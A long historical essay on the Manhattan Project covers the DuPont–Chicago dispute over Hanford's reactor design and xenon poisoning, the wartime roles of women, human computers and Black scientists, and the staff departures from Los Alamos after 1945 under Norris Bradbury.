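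DuPont's engineers did not see the promise of water cooling at first. According to Szilard, they spent half an hour on water and bismuth together when they visited in November, and ranked water last of four systems and helium first. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011), a history based largely on Greenewalt's diary, describes more doubt about helium than Szilard did. Two of the company's senior engineers questioned "whether it is even possible to build this unit", and the team thought a heavy-water reactor more likely to succeed. Some of Chicago's plans were crude. The physicists proposed to run their pilot reactor for a month, let its radioactivity fall, then take it apart with a remote-controlled circular saw and a crane fitted with suction cups.

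Fermi's experiment on 2 December suggested that a large reactor could spare the neutrons that cooling water would absorb. In January 1943 Wigner submitted a detailed design in which river water would flow through aluminum tubes, past pieces of uranium, in a block of graphite. DuPont had by then run into practical difficulties with helium cooling, and it chose Wigner's system in February. In 1946 the Manhattan District's historians reported a consensus that this had been the wiser choice. Wigner's group had saved the company months by having a design ready.

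The change left DuPont with the wrong kind of pilot reactor. Greenewalt had chosen air cooling for the Oak Ridge reactor because, according to the Department of Energy, an air-cooled reactor was quick to build and engineers could learn a good deal from it about helium-cooled ones. Wigner pointed out that it was a poor guide to a water-cooled reactor. Chicago's scientists wanted a water-cooled pilot reactor of 10,000 to 20,000 kilowatts and offered to build it themselves, but DuPont went straight to the full-size plant. The Oak Ridge reactor was still useful for supplying plutonium to test the chemical separation process.

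### Greenewalt and the drawings

Crawford Greenewalt, a 40-year-old chemical engineer who had managed the development of nylon, was DuPont's liaison with Chicago. Groves wanted him to become Compton's executive assistant, but Greenewalt preferred to stay on DuPont's staff. He therefore had no authority over the physicists and expected to rely on "diplomacy and pleading". He wrote in his diary that DuPont had to "infiltrate pile [reactor] design in spite of the fact we aren't very welcome". By early 1943, according to AIP's description of the diary, he had persuaded Compton to reorganize the laboratory along industrial lines.

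Greenewalt kept DuPont's designers at the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, partly so that famous physicists would not intimidate its junior engineers. The physicists felt shut out. Szilard reports that DuPont politely refused an offer to send Fermi to Wilmington and declined Wigner's offer to move there with his whole group. The physicist Herbert Anderson went to Wilmington, found he was not wanted and returned to Chicago.

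DuPont sent its blueprints to Chicago for review instead. Szilard complained that the reviewers could not tell from the blueprints alone whether the reactor would work. He also says that DuPont made many changes to Wigner's design and had withdrawn most of them after four months. Greenewalt found that the physicists' plans for the pilot reactor left many details sketchy. If the same was true of Wigner's design, both sides were partly to blame for such delays.

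Szilard objected more generally to what Chicago called the "question-answer game". If an engineer asked what distance between reactors would be safe, a physicist would make the most pessimistic assumptions and say ten miles. If the engineer had asked him to weigh safety against cost and delay, his answer would have been very different. DuPont could then say that the scientists had recommended a layout that none of them would have chosen.

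Some of Szilard's warnings were sound, though he wrote the memorandum to persuade Bush and had long championed the bismuth system that the government refused to support. In February 1944, four months before the plant was due to start, DuPont still had no reliable way to seal uranium inside aluminum cans, and a leak could have ruined a reactor. He also passed on Wigner's warning that radiation would distort the graphite, and the Hanford reactors began to bow within months. But he was too pessimistic in estimating that the reactors had hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time.

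### The extra channels and xenon poisoning

Wigner's design had 1,500 channels for uranium, and DuPont built 2,004. Weinberg (2004) recalled in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that uranium was very scarce when he and Wigner began work in the spring of 1942, and that Compton told them to manage with 200 tons. DuPont had more to work with, and its larger reactor needed about 50 tons extra. The physicists had chosen the smaller number because of the shortage, not out of overconfidence, though the difference later became the standard example of the engineers' caution.

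The accounts disagree about who asked for the enlargement. Weinberg had heard that Fermi suggested it first and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. In an account from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Babcock, a DuPont colleague, recalled that he and Graves warned their manufacturing director that the planned reactor would probably not reach full power. They were just in time, because the shield blocks, which needed a hole for every channel, were about to leave for Hanford. George Bankoff's letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* instead credits Hood Worthington, another DuPont engineer, who added a third to the capacity, as chemical engineers normally did. Several people may have argued for the change, but DuPont had to approve it. Some scientists thought the company was being too careful.

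The first Hanford reactor started on 13 September 1944. Its operators raised the power over several days, but on the 28th, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, the power dropped and the reactor shut itself down. It restarted after a wait, then shut down again.

When uranium splits, one of the most common fragments is a radioactive form of iodine. Over several hours the iodine turns into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely readily, leaving fewer to split more uranium. The reactor therefore ran well at first and failed only when enough xenon had built up. Once it stopped, it made no new iodine, the remaining xenon decayed into something harmless, and the chain reaction could start again.

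Greenewalt plotted the readings and saw the pattern of radioactive decay, as he recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. The physicist John Wheeler worked out from the timing that one substance was turning into another, and identified them as iodine and xenon using a chart of atomic nuclei. Fermi calculated that more uranium would make up for the lost neutrons. DuPont loaded the spare channels, and the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels in use. Workers removed the first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day.

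Without the spare channels, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at lower power, where less xenon forms. Either would have delayed the plutonium bomb, perhaps by many months. The engineers had included the channels as a margin for unforeseen problems, without anticipating xenon poisoning. Weinberg said in *Alvin M. Weinberg's Interview* (Manhattan Project Voices) that the physicists did not expect it either, although Wheeler had considered the possibility.

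The Oak Ridge reactor had the same problem, but nobody noticed. According to a 1964 article in Physics Today, xenon reduced the multiplication of neutrons by only about one-fortieth of a percent at 500 kilowatts. The water-cooled pilot reactor that the physicists had asked for would have been 20 to 40 times as powerful. If the loss grew in proportion, it would have been between half a percent and one percent, which they could hardly have missed. In asking for this reactor, the physicists had also argued for caution, and their test might have revealed the problem a year before Hanford started.

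### Threats to resign and low morale

The quarrel over DuPont had already damaged the Chicago laboratory by the time the reactor worked. The group planning the pilot reactor threatened to resign when it learned that DuPont would build the reactor in Tennessee instead of at Argonne, outside Chicago. Wigner and Szilard also threatened to resign. Wigner argued that his team had to guide every stage, from design to operation, and that DuPont was too diversified to do the job well.

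In February 1943 Groves and Greenewalt met the laboratory's group leaders. Greenewalt said the scientists' role was to teach the engineers and serve as junior members of the production team. He noted that the atmosphere was "a bit tense". At the end of March Greenewalt had little hope of winning Wigner over.

Wigner stayed, and in April the laboratory put him in charge of designing a heavy-water reactor as a backup. Compton had given way to DuPont on the main plant, and the backup gave his best designers a project of their own. Scientists joined it in large numbers, many from Urey's laboratory at Columbia. DuPont had no engineers to spare for it, so Wigner asked to work with another company. In August a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT supported him and listed suitable firms, but officials soon ordered all the design work to stop.

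Szilard says the order intensely demoralized the staff. He also admits that Fermi and Wigner were not sorry to lose the project, because it had become badly organized. Other managers had requested 130 highly trained people for it without Wigner's approval.

Szilard wrote that by February 1944 one could almost plot Chicago's morale on a graph by counting the lights on after dinner in the physicists' offices, and he added, "At present the lights are out." He blamed constantly changing directives for Franck's decision to give up running the chemistry division, though Franck remained at the laboratory. Szilard was not a neutral witness, but other evidence confirms that many physicists resented DuPont.

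Samuel Allison, then the laboratory's director, wrote to DuPont on 13 March 1944 that he was having "considerable difficulty" finding physicists willing to join the company at Hanford. They thought taking junior jobs there would lower the standing of physicists, who had made the discovery. They also saw no eminent physicists in Hanford's management, and most wanted academic careers, which would be harder to pursue from a company plant. Allison proposed lending them to DuPont.

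The physicists also knew that DuPont paid its engineers more than the laboratory paid its own staff at the same level. Groves had told Greenewalt not to discuss salaries at Chicago because doing so led to complaints. Even so, about half of Hanford's physics section eventually came from the Metallurgical Laboratory. Johnston quotes one physicist who remembered Hanford as "kind of cliquey". But Anderson, whom DuPont had turned away in Wilmington, came to think that only a huge engineering organization could have dealt with so many details. In his memoirs, Wigner regretted having implied that the company had any aim other than making plutonium as fast as possible.

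### The Jeffries report

The Metallurgical Laboratory's staff peaked at about 2,000 in July 1944. Most of the reactor design was finished, so the scientists could expect staff cuts, and some soon moved to Los Alamos. Nobody had told them whether the government would need the laboratory after the war.

That month Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist working with the laboratory, urged Compton to have a committee study the future of atomic research. The committee named the field "nucleonics" and delivered its *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, usually called the Jeffries report, on 18 November. Eilbert (2025) describes in *Nucleonics* how the quarrel over DuPont continued in the committee's discussions. Many of the staff feared that the companies in the project wanted a monopoly. Miles Leverett, an engineer from the oil industry, wanted to open the field to industry, while the physicist Lothar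 Nordheim thought that only scientists outside industry could judge its development without bias.

The committee recommended a compromise in which universities and new laboratories would do basic research, the government would continue to pay for military work, and an independent industry would develop the commercial uses. This would have given the physicists the academic careers in their own field that Allison said most of them wanted. The report did not save any jobs in 1944, but after the war the Metallurgical Laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory, managed by the University of Chicago.

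The scientists had some reason to suspect DuPont of commercial ambitions, since Greenewalt had speculated in 1943 about using reactors to power its chemical plants. But DuPont gave up the position they had feared it would exploit. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find someone else to run Hanford. The Secretary of War pleaded with Carpenter to keep the company there, but he declined, and in 1946 DuPont handed the plant over to General Electric.

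## Women scientists, human computers and technicians

The physicists and engineers who argued over the Hanford reactors were nearly all white men, like most people with physics degrees in 1942. But trained people were so scarce that the project also hired women, and a few Black scientists, for jobs that universities and companies had rarely given them. Few of the women worked as scientists, and many more were technicians, clerks and machine operators. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and the calculations for the Nagasaki bomb depended on their work.

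### How many women

Los Alamos National Laboratory counts 640 women at the wartime laboratory, about 11 percent of its workforce. Around 40 percent of the women belonged to the Women's Army Corps (WAC), the Army's branch for women. *Women, minorities, and the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2015) reprints Ruth Howes and Caroline Herzenberg's breakdown of about 200 women who worked in the technical area, the hospital and the schools in October 1944.

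| Job at Los Alamos, October 1944 | Women |
|---|---|
| Secretaries and clerks | 70 |
| Technicians | 50 |
| Teachers | 25 |
| Scientists | 20 |
| Nurses | 15 |

These women made up about 30 percent of the people in those three places. Their share of the whole post was smaller, presumably because most of the guards, builders and other soldiers were men. It was smaller still on the laboratory's technical and scientific staff, where about 30 of some 1,700 people were women in May 1945, less than 2 percent.

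Hafner and Scharf (2023) write that nearly half of the 640 women were scientists, which would be about 300, or ten times the laboratory's own figure. College Board's *Women Scientists of the Manhattan Project* gives only "several hundred" for the entire project, including engineers and technicians. Hafner and Scharf may have counted everyone with some technical duties.

Comparable figures for Chicago and Oak Ridge are hard to find. The National Park Service says that 10,000 young women operated Oak Ridge's electromagnetic separators. That number is more than two-fifths of the plant's peak staff, but the women probably did not all work there at once, because operator turnover was high.

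According to the Manhattan District's historians, the Army assigned enlisted women to jobs where it wanted workers under close military control, such as coding messages and handling secret files. Los Alamos had about 260 WACs at its peak and Hanford no more than 24. For Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy gives close to 275 and the National Academies give 370. The higher figure may be the number authorized, since the District's historians give 370 as the authorization for enlisted women.

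At first the Army put all the WACs at Los Alamos in "basic jobs", although many had technical training. Some moved up later. Jane Heydorn arrived as a telephone operator who monitored calls for security leaks, then became an electronics technician and built equipment for testing bombs. Norma Gross, who had a master's degree in chemistry, worked on experiments with shock waves.

### Scientists at Chicago, Columbia and Los Alamos

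Leona Woods was 23 and had just finished her doctoral research when she joined Fermi's group at Chicago in 1942. She built the counters that measured neutrons in his first reactor. Each was a tube of gas containing boron, which produced an electrical pulse when it absorbed a neutron. As the physicists added layers of graphite and uranium, the counters showed how close they were to a chain reaction. Woods was the only woman present when they achieved one on 2 December. She later worked on the Hanford reactors.

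Katharine Way, a nuclear physicist, heard rumors of a big project in Chicago, telephoned her former teacher John Wheeler and talked her way in. She and Wigner worked out a formula for how quickly the radioactive products of fission decay, which engineers need to calculate how much heat a reactor gives off after it shuts down. Her work took her to Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which few scientists could visit under Groves's rules. She also signed Szilard's petition.

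Chien-Shiung Wu, who was born in China and took her doctorate at Berkeley in 1940, worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia. Wellerstein credits her with identifying xenon-135, after Fermi called her, as the cause of Hanford's shutdowns, although other accounts credit Wheeler. Both may be right. At Berkeley, Wu had studied the xenon produced by fission, so Fermi probably called her to check what Wheeler had deduced from the timing of the shutdowns.

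Maria Goeppert Mayer, a German-born theorist, was teaching part-time at a women's college when Urey hired her at Columbia. Her group studied separating uranium's isotopes with light, which proved impractical. She then calculated how radiation would behave in the extreme heat of a hydrogen bomb, and in 1945 she went to Los Alamos to continue this work with Teller.

Lilli Hornig, a chemist, worked on plutonium at Los Alamos in what she called a cubbyhole, away from the men. She took readings, but the data went to someone else. She recalled that she could ask questions, but "I never engaged anybody in what we could call a technical discussion". The laboratory later moved her to explosives over fears that plutonium might harm women's fertility.

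Joan Hinton, a graduate student from Wisconsin, had a better experience. She joined Fermi's group and helped build small reactors that used enriched uranium dissolved in water. Few women there worked in her field, experimental physics. Howes and Herzenberg count four, compared with about 25 in chemistry and metallurgy and 16 in theoretical physics.

### Couples, pay and rank

Many universities refused to employ a husband and wife together, and the wife usually went without a job. Mayer worked for years without a regular salary at Johns Hopkins University, where her husband was a professor. Los Alamos avoided this problem because Oppenheimer had persuaded the University of California to waive its rule.

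Groves had a practical reason to favor hiring wives, who needed no extra housing or security investigation. He approved a nursery school partly funded by the government. A 1943 financial report, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave "the release of womanpower" as the justification. John Manley's wife Kay, who had degrees in mathematics and English, said she could work only because the school took their two children.

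A woman who came as someone's wife often had to take whatever job was open, and few women had any authority. Charlotte Serber, the librarian, was the only woman to lead a group at Los Alamos. The OSRD scale, which set many younger scientists' pay by degree and experience, should have limited unequal pay but did not always do so. The physicist Jane Hall got a raise "to bring her salary in line with those of comparable physicists", which implies that she had been paid less. The laboratory dates the raise to 1943 but says she joined only in 1945, after working at Hanford. Her 1946 review described her as "not of secondary importance" on a project she shared with her husband.

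### A calculation by hand

Until the 1940s, a "computer" usually meant a person who did arithmetic for a living, and by then most were women. Los Alamos needed human computers because its theorists could not solve the equations for a bomb exactly. To estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, for example, the theorists had to work out how neutrons would spread through an awkwardly shaped piece of metal, which took long chains of arithmetic.

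In the spring of 1943 the theorists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson set up a computing group with about a dozen volunteers. Many were scientists' wives, including Teller's wife Mici and Bacher's wife Jean, who took turns working mornings and afternoons so that each could look after the other's children. Others applied from outside, such as Margaret Johnson, a mathematics graduate from nearby Española, who walked into the project's Santa Fe office and asked whether it needed someone with her training. The group grew to about 20 people by the end of the summer and eventually to 25. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), WACs made up about half of the group and earned less than the civilians.

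Frankel's wife Mary, who had degrees in mathematics and psychology, broke each scientist's problem into single operations on a form. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives a simple example in which finding the value halfway between two numbers in a table took four rows of the form.

1. Look up the first number and write it down.
2. Look up the second number and write it down.
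3. Add them.
4. Divide the sum by two.

A real problem might have a great many such rows. Mary Frankel divided it among five or six women with desk calculators, who worked on different parts at the same time for a four-hour shift. The form also specified how many decimal places to keep, since too few spoiled the answer and too many wasted time. The group then combined the parts. It ran the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked values along the way. Most problems took from part of a day to a few days.

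Late in 1943 the group could not keep up with the calculations for the gun bomb, and a housing shortage kept the laboratory from hiring more people. Dana Mitchell, who ran purchasing, suggested punched-card machines like those astronomers were using at Columbia.

### The punched-card machines

IBM built these machines for business accounting. Each did one job, such as multiplying two numbers punched on a card, sorting cards or copying them. Operators set up a machine by rewiring a removable panel called a plugboard. Even the halfway value took three machines and eleven steps, and operators carried the cards between machines.

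The laboratory used the machines mainly to simulate implosion. The calculation followed the shock wave from the explosives into the bomb's core in small time steps. For each step, operators fed a deck of cards through about a dozen operations, and the results became the starting point for the next step. When the wave reached the boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines, so the women upstairs did that part by hand and sent the problem back.

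Before the machines arrived in April 1944, the human computers tested the method. Each person did one operation and passed the result to the next person on an index card, and together they worked as fast as the machines were expected to. Feynman then raced them against the machines, and the two sides were nearly level for two days, until the people got tired.

Naomi Livesay was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the punched-card machines. She had completed the coursework for a doctorate in mathematics at Wisconsin, but her professors thought women did not belong in the subject and would give her only a lesser degree in education. The chemist Joseph Hirschfelder, who had taught there, thought this was unfair. He found her a job where she learned to use the machines, and later invited her to Los Alamos. Livesay designed the plugboard wiring and trained and supervised about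 twenty operators, who worked around the clock in three shifts, six days a week. Her title was Assistant Scientist.

Most of the machine operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment. Archer's list of 21 operators, which he thinks is incomplete, includes at least six women, four of them with Army ranks.

Lewis says the first implosion problem took three months. After Feynman told the soldiers what the work was for, they began using cards of different colors for different problems, which let them run up to three at once. They finished 12 problems between April and July 1945. Better machines had arrived in November 1944 and may also have helped. But Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his explanation in March 1945, a month in which the group finished no problems, so the new machines alone had not been enough. Nobody gave the hand-computing group the same explanation.

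### The operators of the uranium separators

Each of Oak Ridge's electromagnetic separators, called calutrons, had an operator who turned knobs on a control panel to keep as much uranium as possible reaching the collectors. At Berkeley, only scientists and engineers had done this job. Tennessee Eastman could not hire enough of them, so it began training young women straight from high school, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

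The company had no trouble attracting applicants. Most other jobs for women in East Tennessee were low-paid ones in textile mills, and according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, women applied for the higher pay, to help the soldiers overseas and to live away from home. Their supervisors told them only that the work was vital to the war. Some of the women later recalled that coworkers who asked too many questions suddenly disappeared from their jobs.

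Nichols, the District Engineer, noticed from production figures that the young women were getting more out of their machines than Lawrence's scientists were. Lawrence replied that his men were experimenting with improvements. They agreed to a week-long race, which the scientists lost. Nichols thought the women won because they had learned to follow instructions as soldiers do, while the scientists could not resist investigating every flicker of a dial. The Department of Energy gives a similar explanation and adds that the women had a better touch with the controls.

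The story of the race seems to rest mainly on Nichols's memory, and details vary: Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing team at Berkeley, while others place it at Oak Ridge. But Nichols had no obvious reason to embarrass Lawrence. The American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes him calling Lawrence "the most dynamic" of the bomb's physicists. The race measured only a week's output, and Lawrence's men were there partly to find improvements that would raise everyone's output later.

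Groves could have cited this race as proof that people work better when they know only their own task, while the card operators' experience suggests the opposite, but the two jobs were different. A calutron operator had a fixed procedure and a supervisor to call when something went wrong, so curiosity slowed production. The card operators sped up by changing their procedure, which required understanding it.

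### Black scientists and segregation

A 1941 executive order banned racial discrimination by war contractors, but the project hired only a few Black scientists, mostly at Chicago and Columbia. At Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, Moddie Taylor analyzed rare-earth metals, and the physicist Jasper Jeffries signed Szilard's petition. Samuel Massie worked on uranium chemistry at Iowa State. At Columbia, William Knox supervised an otherwise all-white section that studied corrosion by the uranium gas used in diffusion. A study prepared for the Manhattan Project's national park found no Black scientists or technicians at Los Alamos before 1947.

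The project lost at least some of the work of J. Ernest Wilkins because of segregation. Wilkins had earned his doctorate in mathematics at 19 and joined Wigner's group at Chicago in 1944. That September, as the group prepared to move to Oak Ridge, Teller wrote to Urey that Wilkins was doing excellent work but could not go with it because he was Black. Teller suggested hiring him for their own research, but Wilkins stayed in Chicago.

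In Oak Ridge, Black workers lived in crude huts, with five men or six women to a room, while white workers' huts held four people. White couples could rent houses, but the town made Black couples live apart. Wellerstein writes that Groves ordered separate but equal housing and his subordinates set out to build a shantytown. Most of the Black people at Oak Ridge and Hanford were laborers or janitors.

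The Army was also segregated, and the National Academies say it had few if any Black soldiers in technical jobs. The Army might send a drafted young white scientist back to his laboratory as a member of the Special Engineer Detachment, but a Black scientist had little chance of this.

### After 1945

Most of the calutron operators lost their jobs soon after the war. Tennessee Eastman shut the first stage of the separators in September 1945 and nearly all the rest at the end of 1946, because the gaseous diffusion plant could do the work more cheaply. The hand-computing group at Los Alamos lasted until the mid-1950s, and some women elsewhere moved from calculating by hand to programming electronic computers.

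The scientists' careers varied more. Wu stayed at Columbia and in 1975 became the first woman to lead the American Physical Society. Hall became Los Alamos's first female assistant director in 1955. The laboratory hired Gross as a civilian when she left the Army. Floy Agnes Lee, a technician from Santa Clara Pueblo who had examined the scientists' blood, earned a doctorate in biology and worked at Argonne. Hinton turned against weapons work, moved to China in 1948 and spent most of her life there on dairy farms. Wilkins became president of the American Nuclear Society, and Taylor taught chemistry at Howard University.

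Wellerstein contrasts the wartime project with the Moon program of the 1960s, when women were 3 percent of NASA's scientists and engineers. But women made up an even smaller share of Los Alamos's technical staff in 1945, so the wartime project seems to have been more open to them mainly in less senior jobs. Mayer's career shows how little the war changed the treatment of married women. After the war, the University of Chicago employed her husband and made her a professor without pay. She developed her model of the atomic nucleus there. The University of California gave her a full professor's salary in 1960, when she was 53, and she won the Nobel Prize for the model three years later.

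## The departures after 1945 and the rebuilding of Los Alamos

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge lost their jobs after the war because the project no longer needed them. Los Alamos still needed its staff because Groves wanted more and better bombs, but most of them wanted to leave.

In July 1945 the laboratory had 1,400 civilian employees and 1,600 military technicians, according to *Norris E. Bradbury*, a National Academies Press account of the man who became director that October. By January 1946 it had about 1,000 people, though that figure may leave out some soldiers, because the machine shops still had 90 of their 120 military machinists that month. The decline then seems to have stopped. About 150 people worked on a bomb test in the Pacific in 1946. Hawkins and colleagues call them roughly an eighth of the staff, which implies a total of about 1,200.

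Truslow and Smith wrote the post-war part of that history in 1946 and 1947, drawing on Bradbury and his division leaders, including Smith himself. Their account is detailed about who left but less impartial about whether Bradbury's measures worked.

### Who left

All the wartime leaders of the technical divisions left within about three months of one another.

| Leader | Division | Left | Went to |
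|---|---|---|---|
| Jerrold Zacharias | Ordnance engineering | 1 November 1945 | MIT |
| Joseph Kennedy | Chemistry and metallurgy, jointly with Smith | 20 December 1945 | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Enrico Fermi | Reactors and special physics problems | 31 December 1945 | University of Chicago |
| Hans Bethe | Theory | 2 January 1946 | Cornell |
| Cyril Smith | Chemistry and metallurgy, jointly with Kennedy | 2 January 1946 | University of Chicago |
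| Robert Bacher | Bomb physics | 15 January 1946 | Cornell |
| George Kistiakowsky | Explosives | 17 January 1946 | Harvard |
| Robert Wilson | Experimental physics | 8 February 1946 | Harvard |

Bethe, Bacher and Kistiakowsky returned to their prewar university positions, as Los Alamos National Laboratory says the senior scientists did, but the other five joined universities where they had not worked before the war. Universities were rebuilding departments that the war had emptied, and physicists had never been so famous. The salaries on offer tempted many people to "shop around", as Hawkins and colleagues put it. Academic leave, which had helped the Army recruit professors, also made it easy for them to go.

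Oppenheimer went back to teaching in California. Dana Mitchell, who had run purchasing, returned to Columbia, and Earl Long, the head of the machine shops, went to Chicago. By the end of 1946 only one member of the British Mission, Ernest Titterton, was still at Los Alamos.

Nearly all the new division leaders had long experience at the laboratory. Max Roy took over explosives, Darol Froman took over the division that worked on the bomb's core, and John Manley, who had coordinated the first bomb experiments, took over physics. Most were running their divisions before their predecessors officially left.

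### Why they left

Professors had an obvious reason to leave, but the war had ended too close to the start of the academic year for most of them to resume teaching at once. Graduate students had a harder choice, because many had interrupted their studies one to three years after a first degree and some now had families to support. They had specialized narrowly and lost touch with academic work, but they feared that not finishing a doctorate would hold them back. Scientists who had just earned doctorates when the war began had spent their whole careers in government laboratories, and many did not know whether they wanted to work at a university, a company or an atomic laboratory.

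Most of the soldiers wanted to leave the military, and Hawkins and colleagues say that most of them became indifferent to the laboratory's work once the war ended.

Secrecy made academic jobs more attractive. Bradbury told the senior staff that many people would rather not know secrets if they could not use them at a university. The laboratory began clearing reports for release, but each went through several reviewers and then to Oak Ridge. By the end of 1946 Oak Ridge had approved about 250 documents, but only about 50 of them had been published in scientific journals or approved for journal publication.

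The laboratory had no agreed purpose. One of its most senior members wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument. Some wanted it to do only peaceful research, while others thought it had to keep designing bombs. Congress had not decided who would control atomic energy, and technical work practically stopped for several months.

Living conditions added to the discontent. The University of California ran the laboratory from another state and the Army ran the town, which irritated many people enough to make them leave. In the winter of 1945-46 the main water line froze, and tank trucks hauled water from the Rio Grande valley for many weeks. The shortage stopped production of explosive castings on 19 December. Bradbury later recalled that the first months of 1946 were his hardest as director.

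Hawkins and colleagues think the water failure drove out people who were already unhappy. The failure cannot explain most of the departures, because the laboratory had already lost much of its staff, and most of the departing division leaders had left or were leaving. It probably mattered more to people who were still undecided about staying, and to their families.

### Bradbury's offer

On Oppenheimer's recommendation, Groves chose Norris Bradbury as the new director. Bradbury was a Stanford physicist and naval officer who had worked on explosives and bomb assembly. He had planned to go back to teaching, but agreed to serve for six months, or until Congress passed a law, and stayed for 25 years. The laboratory's scientists had refused to be run by officers, and Bradbury was still a Navy commander when he outlined his plans, though he soon became a civilian.

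Bradbury told senior staff on 1 October 1945 that "the argument of duty or patriotism can no longer be used", and that Los Alamos was now just another employer. He thought good people would stay only if they found the work interesting, so he proposed letting them do fundamental research, as the best industrial laboratories did, even if it was only distantly related to bombs.

Weapons would remain the main business. Bradbury disliked them, but he thought the country would weaken its position in negotiating international control if it let its lead slip. He wanted a more reliable bomb that was easier to assemble, and experiments to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. He also wanted more test explosions like the one in July, partly because a test gave people a goal, and he said another one "might even be FUN".

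He based the size of the laboratory on the available housing. Los Alamos had about 488 family homes. He assumed that a quarter of the wives would take jobs, which gave about 600 workers, and that about 500 single people would live in dormitories. The total of 1,100 had to include the people who ran the town. About 3,000 people were then doing technical work, so he told his division leaders to plan for a third of their current activity. He therefore expected many of the departures and even needed them. He urged people without degrees to go and finish them, and wanted the good ones to come back afterward.

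### Pay and fixed terms

Bradbury had to replace "no loss, no gain", the wartime rule that matched a scientist's previous pay. He planned to raise salaries before people threatened to leave, and to make only one counteroffer to anyone with an outside job offer. At first the laboratory persuaded officials to waive the federal pay rules case by case. A new salary scale took effect on 1 February 1946, but later raises took so long to approve that they were often too small by the time they arrived.

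The new scale was necessary because other laboratories were already offering more. Even so, many scientists stayed for less than they could earn elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to interesting work, a belief that the country needed it, loyalty to the place where many had started their careers, and the landscape. Bradbury told the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1946 that many people stayed because they and their families liked living there.

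The laboratory also offered civilians contracts running to the middle of 1946, and Groves promised that whichever agency took over would honor them. Soldiers who had done well could have civilian jobs if they agreed to stay at least six months, and the laboratory would ask the Army to discharge them early.

Many soldiers accepted. In the machine shops, about 30 of the men who had served in uniform came back as civilians, a quarter of the peak number. The shops were still so short of people that they sent about a fifth of their metal and plastic orders to firms on the West Coast. The offer gave the laboratory time, but it appealed most to men who wanted to leave the Army, and the laboratory could offer early discharge only once.

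### The journey home

During the war Los Alamos had paid for people's travel home whenever they left, which made it easy to stay a few more months while looking for something better. In the spring of 1946 people who had not decided whether to stay were damaging morale, and Bradbury could not plan a program without knowing who would carry it out. In May he announced that, except in special cases, the laboratory would stop paying for travel home on 1 September.

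Hawkins and colleagues say the deadline's effect was "exactly as expected", because people made up their minds to go or stay, but they do not say how many chose each. The deadline cannot have made the work more attractive, and it must have hastened some departures, but it gave Bradbury a staff he could count on. It also cost almost nothing. It added to the machinists' losses, since the laboratory had cut their hours and, on 1 May, ended the $100 a month it had paid men who left their families behind.

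### Houses and services

Groves had wanted to leave long-term decisions to the new agency, but by January 1946 Congress had still not created it. On 4 January he wrote to Bradbury that Los Alamos would remain in use for at least the next few years, because planning, building and moving to another site would take two years. He promised a water supply of 100 gallons per person a day, better recreation and permanent houses, which by law could cost no more than $7,500 each.

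According to the laboratory history *Los Alamos*, Groves approved plans for the first permanent housing that spring. In the meantime the Army trucked in prefabricated houses from Hanford and turned barracks into apartments, but there was still too little housing. The shortage stopped the shops from hiring machinists, and it was one reason Bradbury moved most of the ordnance engineers to Sandia, near Albuquerque, where housing turned out to be little better.

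A private contractor, the Zia Company, took over much of the town's upkeep from the Army during 1946. The laboratory started a newspaper and persuaded four carmakers to reserve new cars for residents, and the first cars arrived in May. Better housing came too late to explain why people stayed through the winter. Groves's promise that the laboratory would stay at Los Alamos may have mattered more, since it was the first official commitment to the site.

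### The Bikini tests

In December 1945 officials asked Los Alamos to direct a test of atomic bombs against ships at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The laboratory recommended using the same design as the Nagasaki bomb, although it had a newer one that needed testing. It wanted a fair comparison with the damage to a city, and it feared criticism if an untried bomb performed badly.

Many scientists disliked the project because they thought they would learn little for the effort, and the laboratory had to pay a premium to staff it. The work took 150 people almost nine months, cost about a million dollars and nearly stopped the ordnance division's development of better weapons.

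But the two explosions in July 1946 gave the laboratory a deadline when it had few others, and proved that it could still produce working bombs without most of its wartime leaders. Hawkins and colleagues consider this worthwhile despite the drawbacks. The tests probably did more to raise morale than to keep people, and they delayed the improved bomb that Bradbury had made part of his offer.

Bradbury was also less willing to accept danger than the laboratory had been during the war. Two physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with bomb cores in August 1945 and May 1946. Bradbury ordered an end to any practice known to be unsafe, however urgent the work, and after Slotin's death the laboratory developed remote controls for such experiments.

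### Students and consultants

In September 1945 the laboratory opened what its staff jokingly called Los Alamos University. Its lecturers included Kistiakowsky on thermodynamics and the Italian physicist Bruno Rossi on modern physics. About 680 people enrolled and 134 earned college credit. The courses helped soldiers and junior staff return to their studies, but many classes met during working hours and hindered the rebuilding of the laboratory.

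Bradbury had more success with arrangements that did not require anyone to move. He hired former staff as consultants who came back for visits. Some former staff refused any more weapons work, but more were willing to help. Teller led a conference on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946. That August, 57 outsiders, including consultants and staff from the District's other laboratories, spent six days at Los Alamos. Fermi and Bethe were among those who returned in later summers. In July 1946 the laboratory also invited western universities to discuss letting graduate students do their thesis research at Los Alamos.

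Consulting let people pursue the university careers they had left for and let the laboratory keep some of their knowledge. But consultants could not replace people who worked on a problem every day. According to Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues*, Bradbury repeatedly wrote to Groves in 1946 about how many technical staff he was losing.

### Deferments and poaching in peacetime

The draft continued after Japan surrendered, at first only for men under 26. The Manhattan District still supported deferments for young scientists and engineers. Its stated aim was to keep its wartime team "intact" until the President and Congress decided the project's future.

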